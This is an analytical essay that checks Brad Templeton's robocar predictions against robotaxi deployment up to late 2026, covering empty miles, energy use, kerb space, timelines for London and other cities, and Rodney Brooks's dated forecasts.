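Robin Chase, who co-founded the car-sharing company Zipcar, asked in an article whether robocars would improve cities or ruin them. Templeton replied in Robohub's *Will robocars be heaven or hell for our cities?* (2016). By his account, Chase suggested that her Prius could drive around for $1.50 an hour instead of parking. If many owners did that, the streets would fill with empty cars.

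Templeton called it irrational to keep a car driving around to avoid paying for parking, because running a car costs far more than its fuel. At 50 cents a mile and 25 miles an hour, a Prius would cost $12.50 an hour, and he thought the true figure was closer to $20. Parking would be cheaper, especially as robocars could bid for spare spaces some distance away. But an owner who pays by the mile can save money by going slowly. At 5 miles an hour, the same Prius would cost $2.50 an hour, less than many city car parks charge, and it would obstruct other traffic.

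Templeton mostly agreed with the critics about extra travel. He expected more congestion at first, because people who could relax in a traffic jam would try less hard to avoid one, and because people would travel by car more if it became cheaper and better. Longer commutes would become bearable, which would encourage sprawl. *Downsides to robocars* describes a couple with one robocar that takes the first partner to work, drives home empty for the second, and does the same in the evening. He hoped the added traffic would make the public accept new ways of managing roads.

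He was less worried about empty miles. In 2016 he wrote that most research put them at around 15 per cent, and only after everybody had switched. The best current evidence puts the figure much higher. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026) analyses the reports that Waymo files with California's Public Utilities Commission, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars had no passengers for 46.4 per cent of those miles, when they were driving to a pickup or moving about while they waited for a request.

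The share of Waymo's miles driven with passengers rose from 36 per cent in the first month, then levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. Waymo became more efficient in some ways, as empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8, and by the end of 2025 a car waited about 18 minutes between passengers. But the share of miles with passengers stopped rising while the service was still growing fast, which is a bad sign for the 15 per cent estimate. Robotaxis are a long way from the universal use that Templeton had in mind, and a denser network may do better. For now they run about as empty as Uber and Lyft, whose drivers cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a fare, according to earlier research that Abdelhalim cites.

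Templeton also replies, in *On ultralight vehicles vs. large mass transit vehicles*, that a vehicle weighing less than its passengers uses very little energy when it travels empty. That is true, but the empty vehicle still takes up road space.

### The energy use of a Waymo ride

Empty miles and passenger numbers are enough to estimate how today's robotaxis compare with his figures:

BTU per passenger-mile = (kWh per mile × BTU per kWh) ÷ (riders per occupied mile × share of miles with riders)

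Abdelhalim found 1.4 passengers per trip, which can approximate riders per occupied mile. The recent share of miles with riders is 56 per cent. Templeton's 2018 post gives 200 to 240 watt-hours a mile for an electric sedan, so the first row below uses 0.22 kWh. For the light two-seater, the table assumes 0.10 kWh a mile, his upper limit for a one-person car, and 1.2 riders, because groups of three or four need a bigger car. The last column repeats the calculation with 15 per cent of miles empty, as he expected.

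| Robotaxi | kWh per mile | Riders | BTU per passenger-mile, 44% empty | BTU per passenger-mile, 15% empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric sedan | 0.22 | 1.4 | 2,900 | 1,910 |
| Light two-seater | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1,540 | 1,010 |

The sedan uses 2,900 BTU per passenger-mile, the same as the average petrol car in the 2022 Data Book, a little more than urban rail and much less than the average bus. The real figure for Waymo is probably higher, since its vehicles are bulkier than a sedan and have sensors and computers to power. Above 0.27 kWh a mile, they would use more energy per passenger-mile than even the 3,500 BTU car in Templeton's original comparison.

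The two-seater does about twice as well, so Templeton's "right vehicle" argument holds even with today's empty miles. But the vehicle has to be light as well as small. He gives about 1,900 BTU a mile for Tesla's two-seat Roadster, which becomes 2,800 per passenger-mile with 1.2 riders and 44 per cent empty miles, hardly better than the sedan. With the same ridership and empty miles, a robotaxi would have to use about 0.045 kWh a mile to reach his target of 700, less than half of what he expects from a one-person car.

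The result also depends on how the electricity is generated. Templeton has argued more recently on his blog that robotaxis can charge around midday, when solar power is cheap and plentiful. Solar panels burn no fuel, so it makes little sense to include heat lost at a power station in the car's energy use. If only the delivered electricity is counted, the sedan uses about 960 BTU per passenger-mile. Electric trains get the same threefold reduction if they run on the same power, so this improves the comparison for robotaxis against petrol cars and diesel buses but not against rail.

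Clean power does not reduce traffic. With an average of 1.4 riders and 44 per cent of its miles driven empty, a robotaxi drives 1.28 miles for every passenger-mile. A private car drives 0.64 miles with 1.57 people in it, or 0.83 with 1.2. If people switched from their own cars to today's robotaxis, there would therefore be more vehicles on the road, even if nobody travelled any further.

### Parking and the kerb

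Waymo proposes to reduce empty miles by parking its cars between rides. Arielle Fleisher, who manages policy research at the company, wrote in Streetsblog's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that Waymo pays for every empty mile and wants fewer of them. At Waymo's request, researchers at two University of California campuses modelled robotaxis that waited at the kerb between rides and found over 60 per cent fewer empty miles. A reduction of that size would lower the empty share of Waymo's California mileage from 44 per cent to about 24, still above Templeton's figure of 15.

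This complicates his promise about land. A robotaxi can save miles by waiting near its next passenger or save kerb space by going elsewhere, but it is hard to do both in a busy district. Fleisher supports permits and limits, and argues that a kerb space for robotaxis serves far more people than one where a private car sits all day, which is probably true. A reply in Streetsblog's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) objected to giving public space free to "one of the most valuable companies in the world". Charging for the space would meet that objection and fit Templeton's liking for markets in parking.

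He has always expected the larger savings to come later. In 2016 he advised cities to stop forcing developers to build parking, and hoped that most public lots would become parks. The California data cover trips, passengers and miles but not land, so they can't show whether this has begun. They also don't show how many riders would otherwise have taken a bus, driven or stayed at home, which is needed to measure the effect on transit.

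The service may also be too small to have changed much. Waymo's passengers travelled nearly five million miles a month in California by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, but robotaxis made only a fraction of the state's taxi trips. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, describes the cars as "already taxing cities' transportation networks", but a strain on particular streets is different from a measured rise in congestion across a city.

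Templeton told planners in 2016 that it was too early to guide the technology. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, argues nearly the opposite. It says that the effects on congestion and transit depend on regulation, and that some of the benefits may be political, because robotaxis could make old policy goals achievable. Templeton's vans need that political help, since he relies on road charges to fill them. According to NACTO's guide, city officials have few tools, if any, to direct how robotaxi companies operate.

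## When and by what route: the forecasts against deployment

Templeton was more certain that robocars would come than when. In *When can this happen?*, he calls the timing "the most uncertain question". The only year he offers for robocars depends on a president making the Apollo-style pledge he had called for. "With such a bold public pronouncement," he writes, "I believe 2020 is a possible time." Both this essay and the roadmap include material from 2010 or later, so some of the wording may not date from 2008.

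The year fits what he expected of computer chips. He took Moore's law to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months, so chips would double in power eight times between 2008 and 2020 and end up 256 times as powerful. He mistakenly says that "the last factor of 100" comes in the final year. Chips on this schedule become only about 1.6 times as powerful in a year, though the final year's gain would equal nearly 100 times the power of a 2008 chip. The estimate was weaker on software, and he admitted that progress in machine vision was much harder to predict.

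### The ten-step path

The roadmap ends with ten steps that Templeton labels "a likely predicted path". It begins with safety features in expensive cars, then robots on campuses and in car parks, then a car that can take over in an emergency. Experimenters sit behind the wheel on city streets until they find that they never need to touch it, and robocars beat people in driving contests. In the sixth step, "a small, more autocratic country like Singapore or China" allows robocars on some streets and settles the liability problem by decree. The cars there become ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers. Americans then worry about falling behind, and carmakers, parents and campaigners against drunk driving lobby for a workable law. Some Western towns allow robocars, and although a few people die, including children, the cars are eventually accepted because of their safety record.

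The early steps went roughly as he expected, but the United States did not wait for Asia to go first. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Baidu won permission to charge for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, credits Cruise with the first regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. The best safety record is also American, and it is Britain that is now deciding whether to trust results from abroad.

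### What runs today

Waymo has the largest service in the United States. When it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities. Some of these services began with a limited group of riders. Those in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

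California publishes the most reliable ridership figures. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The national total is less certain, but the 4 million trips a month in Herger's title would be about 930,000 a week. Waymo does not publish car counts by city, but Brooks cites estimates for August 2025 totaling 1,836 cars, 800 of them in San Francisco. The recall of June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 cars, so the fleet seems to have at least doubled in under a year.

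Amazon's Zoox uses vehicles with no steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the end of 2025 its rides were free, but passengers had to apply. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its chief executive promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, then cut the promise to about 60. Brooks's mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), still left Tesla out of its count because the cars had a person in the front or a chase car behind. Templeton has since argued that even the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, is probably supervised, since every developer watches its cars remotely when it first removes the employee.

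Several Chinese cities also have driverless services, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Baidu, whose cars stopped in Wuhan in the spring, is preparing to enter London as well.

Deliverbots have made less progress. Templeton thought they might reach city streets before passenger robocars, because a small, slow machine does little damage and "the cargo doesn't care". Brooks counts at least three people in every food delivery by robot: one who loads it, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who takes over when it has problems. The need for a remote operator is a failure because the vehicle's only job is to drive, which does not include loading the food.

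### Scoring the forecasts

Templeton predicted some of these things and merely raised others as possibilities, so the table records how firmly he committed himself.

| Forecast | How he put it | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robocars by 2020 | Possible, if a president made it a national goal | No president did, but Waymo opened a small public service that year |
| Military delivery vehicles first | Firm prediction | Wrong: taxis came first |
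| Whistlecars before robocars | Possibility, under the heading "Whistlecars first?" | Robotaxis arrived without them |
| Singapore or China before the West | Part of the "likely" path | Wrong: the United States opened first |
| Wealthy early buyers | Prediction, if robocars got their own highway lanes | Untested: no such lanes exist, and robotaxis came first |
| No new infrastructure | Firm prediction | Right |
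| Remote human advice in rare cases | Design proposal | Right about the method, doubtful about "rare" |
| Travel below 10 cents a mile | Estimate from assumed costs | Far off |

Templeton based his military forecast on a goal set by Congress that a third of military vehicles should drive themselves by 2015. He treated this political target as a schedule, but the armed forces fell far short of it.

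He did better on infrastructure. The roadmap says that ordinary, decently marked lanes are enough, and he later made this his "first law of robocars". *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* explains that a car that needs altered roads can go only where a city has altered them, and that cities change slowly. Waymo's cars do use ordinary streets. In the same post, Templeton agreed with Ng, who then led Baidu's AI work, that road crews should log their work electronically, but insisted that cars must still recognise cones and machines for themselves. The failures that got Waymo barred from California's freeways suggest that he was right to want both.

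Templeton's roadmap described a specific use for remote advice. If the map shows a traffic light that the car cannot see, the car might ask a person, who "need not be in the car". Waymo's cars did this during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that replies came late and cars blocked the streets. Templeton had foreseen that a car waiting for a confirmed green could block traffic, and thought this acceptable "if that's very rare", but he had not allowed for a whole city's lights failing together.

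Nobody outside the companies knows how often such requests happen on a normal day. Brooks says people believe one happens every few miles, but he gives no source. He expects the rate to determine whether robotaxis make money, because a company that needs many remote staff loses part of what it saves on drivers.

The cost forecast missed by the widest margin. Templeton assumed a $15,000 vehicle that lasts 200,000 miles, which comes to 7.5 cents a mile, plus less than a cent for energy. He says he left out the cost of capital, and he doesn't include insurance, cleaning, repairs or remote staff. He also spreads the cost over all the vehicle's miles, including empty ones. If 15 per cent of miles are empty, 8.5 cents a mile becomes 10 cents for each mile with a rider, and at the 44 per cent in recent California data, it becomes 15 cents.

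Waymo's riders pay far more than the 10 cents a mile Templeton estimated. Waymo's California trips have averaged about 3.3 miles with a passenger aboard. If that holds elsewhere, 4 million trips a month make about 160 million miles a year, which would bring in $16 million at Templeton's price. Brooks put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year when 2025 ended, before most of its new cities opened, which implies an average fare of more than $2 a mile. The gap may narrow, because Templeton was pricing a small, mass-produced electric car and Waymo still runs large ones covered in sensors. Fares would have to fall by a factor of twenty to match his estimate.

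### London on 22 June 2026

At a Wired event in London in 2013, someone asked Templeton when robotaxis would arrive there, and he answered 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars*, Templeton (2026) says the exact date was a joke but that he based it on his real predictions. He calls the prediction "impossibly spot on" and, a few lines later, "almost dead on". His evidence was that three companies were waiting for regulators. He declared success before the date arrived.

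On the strictest reading, a robotaxi has arrived when the public can hire one with nobody at the wheel. By that standard he was wrong. In June 2026 no company offered a commercial service anywhere in the UK, according to the London Assembly (2026), and Waymo was testing in London with a driver at the wheel and no passengers. That month, Houghton (2026), in *Here’s how you can be first to try Uber’s new driverless taxis*, told Londoners to expect the first cabs "in the coming months".

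A looser test would accept a paid ride in a self-driving car with a person ready to take over. Uber and the British company Wayve began offering such rides on 3 September, 73 days after his date. The service had 12 vehicles, while the app had 45,000 other licensed drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). On 1 November the rides still had licensed drivers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

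His own test was whether companies were ready and waiting. A scheme that can permit driverless services had opened on 15 May, and Uber, Lyft, Wayve and Waymo were seeking approval to carry passengers in London, so his count of three was fair. In July the trade body techUK (2026) said applications were awaiting approval from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. But a company that has applied may not be ready. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that by 4 September no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Kersley blames infighting at TfL and a power struggle at City Hall, but also the limits of the technology. The Transport Committee heard evidence of cars hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres.

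Templeton missed the date by any test that requires a service, but it was still a good forecast. If driverless rides begin in London by June 2027, he will have been off by a year over thirteen years. Carmakers and technology executives did much worse. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions they had made by 2017, and none of the 18 now due has come true. But one good forecast proves little about Templeton's method, especially since he chose which of his old predictions to celebrate.

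### Whether driver assistance grows into a robocar

In the roadmap, Templeton expected robocars to develop from driver assistance. Carmakers would sell crash avoidance to rich buyers and then to everyone, and almost all of that technology would "also enable the robocar". The almost uncrashable car "eventually should qualify as a full robocar". An autopilot with a watchful driver would come next. He also proposed recording what drivers did in ordinary cars, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, and checking the software's decisions against the drivers' decisions.

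He later argued nearly the opposite. IEEE Spectrum's *Totally Autonomous Cars May Not Evolve From Semi-Autonomous Ones* reports two of his reasons. People are bad at staying alert while a machine drives, and few would pay for a system they still had to watch. Only 1 or 2 per cent of car buyers chose adaptive cruise control as a separate option, at $1,000 to $2,000. He thought the first true robocar should carry every sensor that might make it safer, whatever the cost, because "the first car is the car of greatest risk". It might still include driver assistance as a backup that could pull the car over.

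Developers also measure progress differently under the two approaches. A driver-assistance company puts its system on nearly every road and tries to make the driver intervene less often. Templeton thinks the only level of automation that matters is unmanned operation, and a developer should start on easy roads with nobody at the wheel, then add harder ones. Waymo expands this way, city by city.

Tesla has followed his 2008 roadmap much more closely. It sells customers a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and tries to improve it until nobody needs to supervise. In the release notes for version 15, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of "critical interventions" but, as Templeton points out, neither defines the term nor publishes the underlying numbers. The claim means little without those details, because a 25-fold gain could still leave a system that needs watching. If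 the old version needed a critical intervention every 1,000 miles, for example, the new one would need one every 25,000, while human drivers in Waymo's comparison went about 265,000 miles between injury crashes. The two distances are not equivalent, since most interventions would not have prevented an injury.

The sales argument has held up poorly. Brooks notes that many Tesla buyers paid for the software in advance, although they were attracted by the promise that their cars would soon earn money as robotaxis. The argument about alertness has held up better. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise, the three companies Brooks recognises as having run driverless services in the United States, all set out to remove the driver. Tesla could still prove that the gradual route works by running a large fleet with nobody in the cars or watching each one remotely.

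### Rodney Brooks and the pace of change

Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot and taught at MIT, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2021 | Brooks does not count Cruise or Waymo, because people help remotely |
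| The same in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo has passed 10, but only with dedicated taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 13 or 14 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo offers something close |
| Service on every street in Greenwich Village | 2035 | Not yet |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | None has |

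His caution has served him well, but a "no earlier than" prediction can be wrong only if the event happens before the date given. Templeton's "possible time" is just as hard to refute.

The score for Brooks's 2032 prediction depends heavily on definitions. He concedes that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He does not call it a miss, because he meant cars that drive without human help and Waymo sometimes chooses its own stopping places. For the 50-city prediction, Brooks now accepts remote help, which makes his forecast easier to beat. If he also accepted it for the 2032 prediction, that prediction would have been far too pessimistic.

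He also underestimated Waymo this year. He expected it to reach ten cities in 2026, which meant it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. It is now in 14 cities, so it would need to grow about three and a half times. That still looks unlikely, particularly while Waymo is off the freeways.

The two men disagreed about pedestrians. Brooks had argued in an earlier essay that drivers and pedestrians negotiate with gestures and eye contact, that people want to know a driver has seen them, and that overly cautious cars might never get out of a side street in a crowd. In his reply, Templeton suggested that a car could use infrared light to detect when a pedestrian looks at it, then flash a light back. He added that developers could avoid the hardest streets until they had solved them. If people learned to step out in front of robocars because the cars always brake, he predicted,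 annoyed passengers would send the recordings to the police, who might one day mail the worst offender 50 tickets. He recognized that this could produce streets that belong only to cars, and said that nobody should want that.

Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries favours Templeton on safety, but Brooks has a good example, from outside his house, of the cars' trouble communicating with people. In November 2025 an empty Waymo came down his steep San Francisco street towards a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. Brooks thought the car had not seen the driver behind the truck, so he walked straight at it to make it back away. A human driver would have understood, but the Waymo tried to pass twice more, and he blocked it each time. Eventually it turned round, probably after a remote operator stepped in.
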